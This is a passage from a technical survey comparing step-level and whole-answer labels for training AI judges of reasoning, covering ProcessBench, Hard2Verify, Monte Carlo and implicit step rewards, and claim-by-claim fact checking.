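The two comparisons with identical episodes show that step labels are more useful than whole-episode labels, but not that the benefit justifies their cost. In mathematics, where outcome labels are almost free, a developer with a fixed budget could train a judge on far more solutions by using outcome labels instead of step labels. The large-model comparison resembles that choice, and the step-trained judge did better with less than a tenth as many solutions. But it also benefited from selected data, so the result is only suggestive.

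Among studies of prose, Wu and colleagues come closest to comparing detailed and whole-answer labels at equal cost, and the detailed labels did at least as well on every human evaluation measure. A developer would still have to design error types for each new task, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge takes considerable manual work.

### ProcessBench: naming the first wrong step

A judge can choose a good solution without knowing where the bad ones went wrong. Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench benchmark directly tests whether judges can locate errors. A judge reads a mathematical solution and must either identify the first wrong step or declare that every step is correct.

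In one problem, the solver must find a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 such that $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. The solver correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then writes that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$. The judge has to name this step, because the right-hand side should have a minus sign. The benchmark ignores later steps because people can reasonably disagree about whether valid algebra based on an earlier mistake is "correct".

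The score combines two accuracies. Let $a_e$ be the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and $a_c$ the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

This F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions a judge accepts and the share of errors it locates ($a_e$), whereas the usual F1 combines precision and recall. A judge that accepts everything has $a_e = 0$ and scores 0, however rare errors are. One step-trained judge accepted 86.1% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 29.8% of the errors, so it scored 44.3, compared with 58 under an ordinary average.

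Three experts agreed on the label for each of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions. When the first three disagreed, the team added up to two more, but it still discarded about 30% of the candidate solutions. The remaining errors are therefore probably clearer than typical ones.

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on PRM800K, the public release of Lightman and colleagues' step labels. Before this training, the model scored 19.9 when prompted to find errors, and afterwards it scored 56.5. A judge trained on automatic estimates of how often each step led to a right answer scored 31.5. But some general models did better without training for the task. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9.

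There was no version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on outcome labels for comparison. The closest substitute is an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge trained on outcome labels, with a modified training method, in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. The paper located errors using the change in the judge's score from one step to the next.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
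|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes (Llama, 8B) | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 |
| Human step labels (Qwen, 7B) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |

The two judges score about the same on grade-school problems, but the step-trained one leads by about 15 points on everything harder. This fits the difference between the GSM8K and MATH experiments. However, the judges started from different models, and the researchers tuned the Llama judge's settings on GSM8K, which inflates its score there. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) offers some support, using judges trained in a shared setup. A judge trained on automatically generated step labels scored very low on ProcessBench, and the paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this task.

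By late 2026, the best step-trained judges scored higher on ProcessBench than most general models, but lower than the strongest. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 step-trained judges and 11 general models. The best two step-trained judges scored 78.3 and 77.8. Only three general models did better, all with extended reasoning switched on. GPT-5.5 scored 80.1 (72.7 without it), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 81.0 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.4. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer step-trained judge with 14 billion parameters, which reads the later steps before judging each one. It scored 75.8. None of these scores beats the 87.9 that o1-mini achieved in 2024. Small gaps between studies mean little, though. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 in the original ProcessBench study, which took a majority vote over eight attempts, and 52.6 in a 2026 study.

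### Hard2Verify: harder proofs, much wider gaps

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than ProcessBench, in which most problems have a short final answer and weaker models wrote the solutions. Its problems come from recent olympiads and similar competitions, and most are open-ended, such as proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, and mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

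The benchmark has three tasks, all scored by the same formula as ProcessBench. For the whole-solution task, a solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

| Judge | Is the whole solution correct? | Is each step correct? | Where is the first error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 70.9 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.8 | 62.3 | 45.4 |
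| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (step-trained) | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Universal-PRM-7B (step-trained) | 41.5 | 60.3 | 26.0 |

The small open model gpt-oss-20B comes within about two points of Gemini on whole solutions but is 12 points behind on individual steps. A judge can score well on whole solutions but locate errors poorly, because objecting to the wrong step still counts as rejecting a bad solution. The two step-trained judges, the best two from the ProcessBench comparison, both do far worse here than GPT-5.

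Weak judges fail mainly by accepting almost every step. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 on the equivalent task here. In one case, a solution proved a claim for a single input and then asserted it in general, and an open-weight judge accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Pandit and colleagues note that judges better at solving hard problems generally rank higher, and suggest that a judge may need some of that ability to check a solution.

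The prompt given to a general model also matters. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and used those verdicts to find the first error, GPT-5's score for locating it rose from 69.7 to 75.7, and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8. But the score of Seed-OSS-36B, a weaker model, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning also helped gpt-oss-120B, which scored 61.5 on individual steps at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest.

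The top scores had barely changed by August 2026. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-5.4 at 85.3 on individual steps with the original prompt, slightly below GPT-5's result. With their own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. About 82% of the steps Opus flagged were wrong, but it caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

Running a cheap model several times can catch many of the errors that a single judge misses. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120B inspect each solution separately and then discuss their findings. Together they scored 82.3, which was 13 points above the best single copy. Judging all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Opus. Across the study, most of the gain came from pooling the judges' findings, and listing everything that any judge had flagged did nearly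 as well as discussion. Majority voting did much worse because the judges seldom flagged exactly the same step, so the vote discarded local errors that only a minority had found.

### Have general models made step labels less valuable?

A developer checking difficult mathematics in late 2026 would do better to prompt a strong reasoning model than to use any of the step-trained judges in these tests. That doesn't prove that such a model can learn to find errors without step labels, because companies such as OpenAI keep their training methods secret and may use step labels.

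DeepSeek-R1's developers abandoned process reward models and trained its reasoning mainly by rewarding correct final answers, yet it beats both step-trained judges in the table on all three tasks. It is also a far larger model, so the result shows that scale and long reasoning can make up for missing step labels. At a fixed model size, step labels can still make a large difference, as they did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

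Small step-trained judges also remain attractive when a developer has to score millions of solutions. The 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM scores 74.3 on ProcessBench, only about six points below GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning. But step-trained judges do this well only when the solutions resemble their training data. Sun and colleagues had annotators label 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.4 on these solutions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, without extended reasoning, fell only from 83.4 to 63.8.

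Part of the problem is that most step-trained judges were trained only on mathematics. VersaPRM, a judge with 8 billion parameters whose training covered other subjects, scored 34.1, close to the score of a mathematics judge nine times its size. Step labels from the subject being judged therefore seem to help, but collecting them for every subject would be expensive.

The two kinds of judge also make different mistakes. Among the four best of each kind, the step-trained judges passed over the first error in 52.7% of faulty solutions, compared with 26.6% for the general models. The general models objected to a correct step before reaching the real error in 28.6% of cases, compared with 22.7% for the step-trained judges. GPT-5.5 did so in 41.7%. A developer who replaces a step-trained judge with a general model may therefore catch more errors but spend more time on false alarms.

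Even if developers stop training judges on step labels, they still need those labels to find out which errors a judge misses. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human work, or over two and a half hours per solution. Proof checkers such as Lean verify each step of formalised mathematics automatically, but solutions in ordinary language still need human readers.

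## Can step-level judgements be recovered from whole-episode labels?

Experts need hours to label the steps of one hard proof, so researchers have tried to compute step labels from verdicts on whole solutions. Most of this work is in mathematics, where the verdict usually comes from an automatic check of the final answer.

### Finishing the solution many times

Monte Carlo estimation judges a step by what can still happen after it. A language model receives the solution up to and including step $t$ and writes the rest $n$ times. The step's value is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer:

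$$\hat v_t = \frac{\text{continuations from step } t \text{ with the right answer}}{n}$$

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team used eight continuations per step. They tried soft labels, which give the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and hard labels, which mark a step wrong only if all eight fail. They discarded every step after the first one marked wrong.

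The method assumes that a solver usually finishes from a correct step and rarely recovers from a wrong one. In the solution to the problem about Tim's cable bill, one line overlooks the word "each" and prices a bundle at $8 instead of $16. Suppose a model continues eight times from that line. Six continuations keep the $8 price and give Tim's savings as $42. The other two correct the price and reach the right answer, $34. The soft label is then 0.25 and the hard label is "correct", although the line is wrong.

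Even a low repair rate can produce bad hard labels. If each of the eight continuations has a 10% chance of fixing the mistake, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. At 20%, it is 83%.

Valid steps can also get the wrong label. Suppose a step in an olympiad problem is correct, but the model solves the problem from there only 10% of the time. All eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and when they do, the step is marked wrong. This valid step and the mistake with a 10% chance of repair get the same distribution of labels. More continuations would measure the 10% more precisely, but they wouldn't show which of the two steps is wrong.

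Monte Carlo estimation also depends on an automatic check, because the method generates 80 new endings for a ten-step solution and each needs a verdict. A program can quickly check 80 final answers, but having people grade 80 endings of an essay to label its paragraphs would be impractical.

### Monte Carlo labels against human ones

Zhang and colleagues tested how good these labels are by training judges from the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of step label. They evaluated each judge on ProcessBench, which requires it to identify the first wrong step, and on how well it chose the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems.

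| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A prompted language model | The same 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The Monte Carlo judge was the worst at locating errors, despite training on more than three times as many solutions as the judge trained on human labels. It beat that judge on grade-school problems, scoring 74.0 to 68.2, but did poorly on hard ones. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, it located only 12.1% of the errors and accepted only 54.4% of the correct solutions, compared with about 30% and 86% for the judge trained on human labels.

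This judge often missed errors and often rejected correct solutions. Leniency would explain the missed errors but not the rejected solutions. Both would be expected if the judge's training labels marked repairable mistakes as correct, and marked valid steps as wrong in problems the solver couldn't finish.

To fix this, the Qwen team kept only the solutions where Monte Carlo estimation and the prompted model agreed on the location of the error. About 40% of the data survived, and a judge trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the prompted model's labels. The team's released judges, including the 72-billion-parameter one that scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, use this filter. Because the prompted model had read every step, their scores are not evidence that step-level judgements can be recovered from outcomes alone.

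### How best-of-N testing favoured outcome judges

The three judges rank in the opposite order in the table's best-of-8 column. The differences are about a point, and taking the most common answer did better than any of the judges, at 66.2%. But there is good reason to expect the reversal, because best-of-N testing checks only whether the chosen solution has the right final answer. If a candidate reaches the right answer through faulty algebra, a judge that detects the fault marks it down and may choose a solution with a wrong answer instead, so it can score lower than a judge that misses the fault.

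ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. A judge trained on Math-Shepherd, an open dataset with Monte Carlo labels, located the error in 1.2% of them. The judge trained on human step labels located it in 28.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the process judges built by other teams gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually contains the answer, and the lowest score has the most influence when a developer multiplies the step scores or takes their minimum. So these judges, which were meant to assess reasoning, were often selecting solutions by their final answers. Developers who tuned their judges on best-of-N results would have had no reason to notice this.

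The best way to combine step scores also depends on the labels. Judges trained on Monte Carlo labels chose better solutions using only the last step's score, while the other judges did better using the product or minimum of the step scores. The estimated chance of success at the last step already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying the estimates counts the same evidence repeatedly.

### Subtracting one score from the next

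A cheaper idea is to run a whole-answer judge on unfinished answers. A *prefix* is the part of an answer from its beginning to the end of some step. If $r(x, y_{1:t})$ is the judge's score for the first $t$ steps of an answer to prompt $x$, then the score for step $t$ is the change it causes:

$$d_t = r(x, y_{1:t}) - r(x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Wu and colleagues scored sentences for toxicity this way. The method needs no step labels or continuations, but it assumes that the judge's score for an unfinished answer is meaningful.

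An ordinary reward model mostly can't recover step-level judgements from whole-episode labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* tested how often a judge's scores halfway through two answers predicted which answer people preferred. A judge built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the preferred answer 90.3% of the time from the full text. From the first halves it managed only 50.4%, no better than guessing, even though the first half of an answer contains some evidence about its quality. The developers had trained the judge's score only at the last token.

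Much larger judges may do better. When Zhang and colleagues gave a 72-billion-parameter outcome judge each prefix as if it were a complete solution, it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench. That beats several smaller judges trained on Monte Carlo labels but is far below the 56.5 scored by a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on human step labels.

Training the differences directly runs into the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues described. When the differences are added up, everything cancels except the scores of the full and empty answers, so a developer who fits the sum to human preferences is training an ordinary whole-answer judge.

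Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, avoid the cancellation by giving each sentence's difference a learned weight $w_i$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

The weight comes from comparing the judge's internal representation of the text so far with its representation of the full answer. On RewardBench, a test of preferences between whole answers, the judge with equal weights was 78.0% accurate, the same as an ordinary whole-answer judge. With learned weights it reached 80.7%.

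The sentence scores also worked better as rewards. Qiu and colleagues trained a small chat model on them and had DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of other models. The chat model won 58.5% of comparisons against a model trained on whole-answer rewards, 76.5% against one trained on differences taken from an ordinary judge, and 79.1% against the model they all started from. Training on the ordinary judge's differences had therefore barely improved the starting model.

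None of these results shows that the sentence scores locate errors, and RewardBench compares only whole answers. In the researchers' illustration, a student is thinking of dropping out of college, and the judge scores two practical suggestions above a sentence that has little to do with the question. That is encouraging, but an irrelevant sentence is easier to spot than a wrong date.

### Implicit rewards

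Another way to get step scores is to use a language model's own probabilities as the judge. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, trains a second copy, $\pi_\theta$, and defines the reward for an answer as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. Training raises this reward for good answers and lowers it for bad ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and each step's implicit reward is the sum over its own tokens. If training has made a token half as likely as before, that token contributes $\beta \log 0.5$, or $-0.69\beta$.

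Here the developer gets a score for every step without labelling any steps, but the whole-episode label applies only to the total of those scores. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that every step in a solution therefore gets the same training signal, whether or not it caused the failure.

Implicit rewards can also make whole-answer verdicts worse. In the tests with half-finished answers, a 32-billion-parameter implicit judge was 78.3% accurate halfway through, compared with 60.1% for the ordinary judge. On full answers, it was 82.6% accurate, compared with 93.5% for the ordinary judge.

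### Making the unfinished scores predict the final one

*Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling*, the method that *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* introduces, keeps the ordinary judge and adds two penalties to its loss. Write $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ and $r_K$ for the final score. For each answer, the additional terms are

$$a\sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \bar r_{k+1}\big)^2 + b\sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \bar r_K\big)^2$$

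The first term discourages sudden jumps from one token to the next. The second pulls every score towards the final one. Training treats the barred values as fixed targets, so it moves the earlier scores towards the later ones. The main experiments used $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.01$.

The score that minimises the second penalty is the average final score of answers that begin the same way. This is close to Monte Carlo estimation, with the training answers serving as the continuations, but it takes much less work because it doesn't require generating new endings. The score still predicts how an answer will turn out, which the paper acknowledges isn't the same as the quality of the text so far.

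The penalties raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on first halves from 50.4% to 78.1%, while its accuracy on full answers barely changed (from 90.3% to 89.7%). When an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the new judge's score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

However, a drop in the score doesn't always mean an error. In an answer to a question about the capital of Italy, the judge's score fell during the words "It is" and rose again at "Rome". It also fell when the answer correctly added "also known as The Eternal City", then partly recovered. A developer who flagged every drop would flag these harmless words along with real mistakes.

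On ProcessBench, a judge trained this way on solutions labelled only by their final answers averaged 44.9. The best implicit judge, built on the same Llama model and trained on the same reasoning data, averaged 43.2. When the new method used general chat preferences instead of mathematical solutions, the score fell to 23.7. Those preferences are much more like the labels that developers collect for prose, so the 44.9 says little about how well the method would locate errors outside mathematics. (The test was also mathematical, which puts a judge trained on chat at a disadvantage.)

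### Learning which step to blame

The methods described so far score a step by its effect on the outcome or on the judge's score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* starts from the rule that a solution is correct only if every step is correct, and trains the judge to identify which step made the solution incorrect. This is multiple-instance learning, with prefixes of the solution as the instances. The judge outputs $p_t$, the probability that the solution contains an error by the end of step $t$. If a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too.

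Jia and colleagues tried the obvious approach of using the highest $p_t$ as the prediction for the whole solution, but it failed because training produced an outcome judge. The judge gave nearly every early prefix a probability close to zero and raised the probability only at the final step. The last prefix is the entire solution, so the judge could fit every label from that prefix alone.

Their solution is a weighted average in which higher probabilities get more weight:

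$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

A small $\alpha$ makes this nearly the same as taking the maximum, while a large one makes it nearly a plain average. Suppose a rejected solution has ten steps and the first error is in the fourth:

| Prefixes the judge flags with certainty | $\hat p$ at $\alpha = 1$ | $\hat p$ at $\alpha = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
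| Only the last | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| From the fourth onwards (correct) | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| All ten | 1 | 1 |

Training pushes $\hat p$ towards 1. At $\alpha = 1$, flagging only the last prefix is no longer enough. But flagging all ten would fit this label best, even though the first three contain no error. Only accepted solutions with similar openings can lower the judge's scores for those three. At $\alpha = 0.2$, training does less to encourage flagging them, but also less to encourage flagging any other prefix before the last.

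Jia and colleagues prove that for small enough $\alpha$, the correct prefix labels minimise the expected loss, provided that correct prefixes don't appear overwhelmingly in failed solutions. The proof concerns the best possible judge and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In practice, they treat the weights as fixed during each update. Otherwise, the update would give an extra increase to probabilities that are already high, and an early wrong guess about the location of the error would reinforce itself.

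They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the Math-Shepherd solutions, using only whether each final answer was right. It scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a judge trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions and 32.5 for an implicit judge. They chose $\alpha$ using ProcessBench's MATH problems, which gives their method a small advantage, though they also tuned the implicit judge's threshold on those problems.

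### Cleaner labels for whole solutions

In a second experiment, with better labels, Jia and colleagues took about 30,000 solutions with human step labels, half of which contained an error. They replaced each solution's step labels with a single label for whether it contained any error. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on these single labels scored 64.3, close to the score of a judge trained on the step labels. They picked the best of several values of $\alpha$ after seeing the ProcessBench results, so the true gap may be slightly larger.

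They repeated the comparison on reasoning in 14 subjects, including law, physics and psychology, this time choosing $\alpha$ on separate data. The judge trained on whole-solution labels scored 46.0 at finding the first error, compared with 49.5 for the judge trained on step labels. Neither judge did well, since both wrongly objected to about two-thirds of the correct solutions.

These results show that a judge can learn to locate errors from whole-solution labels alone, if those labels are reliable. But these labels were reliable because people had already checked the solutions step by step. Once an annotator has found an error, recording its location takes almost no extra work, so leaving it out has little benefit. The method would be more useful where whole-solution labels are reliable without step-by-step checking.

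It isn't clear how much of the rise from 40.2 to 64.3 came from the cleaner labels, because the second judge also used a newer base model and different solutions. Jia and colleagues tested label errors separately by replacing 20% of the correct solutions with faulty ones and still labelling them correct. The score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0, which suggests the method can tolerate some of the mistakes people make when they accept a faulty answer. But people who grade prose tend to overlook the same kinds of fault repeatedly, which could harm the judge more.

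### Allowing for mistakes that get repaired

The weakest-link rule has no place for a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* gives the judge two probabilities for each step. The *break* probability $b_t$ is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid until then, and the *repair* probability $c_t$ is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, then

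$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,c_t$$

with $g_0 = 1$. Suppose the line that misprices Tim's bundle has a break probability of 0.9. Validity falls to 0.1. If the next line corrects the price, with a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, validity rises to $0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.8$, or about 0.82. The judge can then flag the bad line and still accept the right final answer, whereas the weakest-link rule would treat that answer's label as evidence that the line was correct.

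The outcome label trains the final $g_T$, which depends on all the break and repair probabilities, so the training signal also reaches the earlier steps. The signal to an earlier step is weak if a later step would almost certainly repair any error, because the outcome then depends little on what came before.

The full method also uses human step labels, from a fifth of the PRM800K dataset. The researchers tested each kind of label separately, with the same 4-billion-parameter base model:

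| Judge | Step labels | Outcome labels | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome copied to every step | No | Yes | 37.6 |
| State propagation | No | Yes | 56.2 |
| Ordinary process reward model | Yes | No | 56.6 |
| State propagation | Yes | No | 58.3 |
| State propagation | Yes | Yes | 65.8 |

Linking the steps together raised the score of the judge trained on outcome labels by almost 19 points, to about the level of an ordinary judge trained on step labels. The outcome labels were unusually clean because another reward model had helped filter out doubtful solutions. The judges trained on step labels used only a fifth of those available, so 56.6 is a fairly easy score to match.

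More outcome labels didn't help the judge much with locating errors. Increasing the ratio of outcome-labelled to step-labelled solutions from 1:1 to 9:1 improved its ability to guide a search for solutions, but its ProcessBench score stayed roughly flat.

### Suspicious tokens and unsafe moments

Researchers have applied the same idea to hallucinations, where a false name or date may occupy only a few tokens of an answer. Many detectors read a language model's internal state at one fixed position, such as the last token. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) introduces HaMI, a detector that scores every token and uses roughly the highest-scoring tenth, or five tokens from a 40-token answer.

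Let $\bar s^{+}$ be the average score of the selected tokens in an answer with a hallucination, and $\bar s^{-}$ the same average for a correct answer. The main loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \bar s^{+} + \bar s^{-}$$

Training raises the highest token scores in hallucinated answers and lowers them in correct ones. Lowering them trains the detector not to flag tokens that merely resemble errors, such as unusual but accurate names. Another loss term keeps neighbouring tokens' scores similar, which reduces noise but must also blur the exact location of an error.

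In Niu and colleagues' study, the labels cover whole answers and come from GPT-4.1 rather than people. The study measures how well the detector separates hallucinated answers from correct ones, which doesn't show whether the tokens it selected were the false ones. A token's internal state also carries information about earlier text, so a detector could score well by relying on a token after the error.

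HaMI's strongest version also has the model answer each question several times and uses the consistency of the answers as extra evidence. Fujikawa and Sato found that this made the process take 7 to 34 times as long. Their own detector added only about 0.5% to the time, and it was competitive with HaMI at classifying short answers and better at classifying long ones. But it doesn't score each token separately, so it gives less information than HaMI about where the error is.

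TraCeS applies this kind of learning to an agent's behaviour over time. It uses labels on whole trajectories to learn which moments violated a safety requirement.

### How much of the gap do these methods close?

Several of the mathematical judges started from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so their ProcessBench scores can be roughly compared. The last column shows each method's average score on a scale from 0% (the untrained model) to 100% (the judge trained on human step labels).

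| Training labels or method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted model) | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 | 0% |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 25% |
| Implicit rewards | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 | 34% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 55% |
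| Weakest link, final answers only | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 | 55% |
| Human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 100% |

Results differ greatly between easy and hard problems, which the averages don't show. The best methods match or beat human step labels on grade-school problems, but none closes more than about a third of the gap on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH together. Final-answer labels and Monte Carlo labels are both less reliable on hard problems.

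The training data matter as much as the method. Monte Carlo labels closed 25% of the gap with one dataset and 55% with another, which was about twice the size and used stronger models to write and continue the solutions. Implicit rewards scored 32.5 here but 43.2 when a different team trained a Llama model on other data. Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling can't be placed in the table because its score of 44.9 also comes from a Llama model, and there is no matching model trained on human step labels to compare it with.

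In a separate comparison, state propagation closed 90% of the gap between copied outcome labels and the same method trained on step labels. That is the best result for labels based on final answers, but it depends on filtered labels and a comparison judge that used a fifth of the human data. A fairer test would train all of these methods on the same solutions, use the full set of human step labels as the target, and report results on hard problems separately.

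## Does checking claim by claim find what a single verdict misses?

A developer can change how a judge evaluates a text without retraining the judge. In *claim-by-claim judging*, the judge splits the text into small claims, checks each one and combines the results. In *holistic judging*, it gives one verdict on the whole text. A developer can use either method with a judge trained on any kind of label, or with a general-purpose model that has no training for the task.

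The main argument for checking claims separately is that correct material can hide a local error from a judge that gives a single verdict. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) makes this argument for its own detector. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found a similar problem within individual statements. The checker tended to accept unsplit statements with several parts when it had evidence for only some of those parts.

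### From a paragraph to a list of verdicts

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) popularized claim-by-claim checking. It checked biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so even a sentence was too large a unit for a single verdict.

Suppose a model writes this biography:

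> Mary I became Queen of England in 1553. She was the daughter of Henry VIII and Anne Boleyn. She lost her place in the line of succession, and her half-brother Edward VI became king in 1547.

The judge first splits the text into claims. It then rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, here by replacing "she" with "Mary I". Next it searches a trusted source for relevant passages and decides whether they support the claim.

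| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mary I became Queen of England in 1553 | Supported |
| Mary I was a daughter of Henry VIII | Supported |
| Mary I was a daughter of Anne Boleyn | Not supported (her mother was Catherine of Aragon) |
| Mary I lost her place in the line of succession | Supported |
| Mary I's half-brother Edward VI became king in 1547 | Supported |

Finally, the judge combines the verdicts. FActScore takes the share of claims that the source supports. If $A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$ and $C$ is the source, then

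$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

which is 4/5, or 0.8, for this biography.

The biography also never explains how Mary became queen after losing her place in the succession. Min and colleagues use this omission to show that a text can score well and still leave out something essential. Each verdict covers a claim in the text, so none covers the omission. Deleting the claim about Anne Boleyn would raise the score to 1, but the explanation would still be missing.

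### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this matters. In a single call, a judge reads a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, then labels the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that is correct but leaves out part of the reference should count as partially supported. Zhang compared four prompts:

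- **Holistic:** give one verdict, considering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail.
- **Split the answer:** list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference.
- **Split the reference:** list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each.
- **Split both:** make and check both lists.

Each of three datasets supplied 200 questions with two candidate answers each, making 400 rows per dataset. One candidate for each question was an exact copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the other candidate was a false answer. In ASQA, whose questions are ambiguous, and QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, the other candidate contained only the first half of the known answers. The table shows the percentage of rows that each judge labelled correctly.

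| Dataset | Judge | Holistic | Split the answer | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.00 | 77.75 | 97.50 | 90.00 |
| ASQA | GPT-4.1 | 72.00 | 56.50 | 93.25 | 80.25 |
| ASQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 69.75 | 55.00 | 86.75 | 75.50 |
| ASQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.00 | 71.50 | – | – |
| QAMPARI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.25 | 97.50 | 99.50 | 98.25 |
| QAMPARI | GPT-4.1 | 99.75 | 92.75 | 99.50 | 98.75 |
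| QAMPARI | Gemini Flash Lite | 99.25 | 95.25 | 99.75 | 99.25 |
| QAMPARI | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.50 | 96.25 | – | – |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.00 | 97.50 | 98.50 | 98.00 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 96.75 | 97.75 | 97.25 | 98.00 |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 93.00 | 96.25 | 95.50 | 96.75 |
| TruthfulQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.50 | 97.50 | – | – |

On ASQA, splitting the answer did worse than one holistic verdict by 7.25 to 15.5 points. Nearly all the errors were on incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled only 16% of these as partial when it split the answer, compared with 46.5% when it judged holistically and 87% when it split the reference. For example, one question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 1923 for the bridge and 1928 for its arch, but the answer being judged gives only 1923. When Opus split that answer, it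 found nothing false and labelled it supported. Holistic judging and splitting the reference both caught the omission.

The holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main answer-splitting prompt didn't, which could explain part of the gap. But when Zhang tested 50 ASQA rows with an answer-splitting prompt that did mention it, Opus still scored only 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt.

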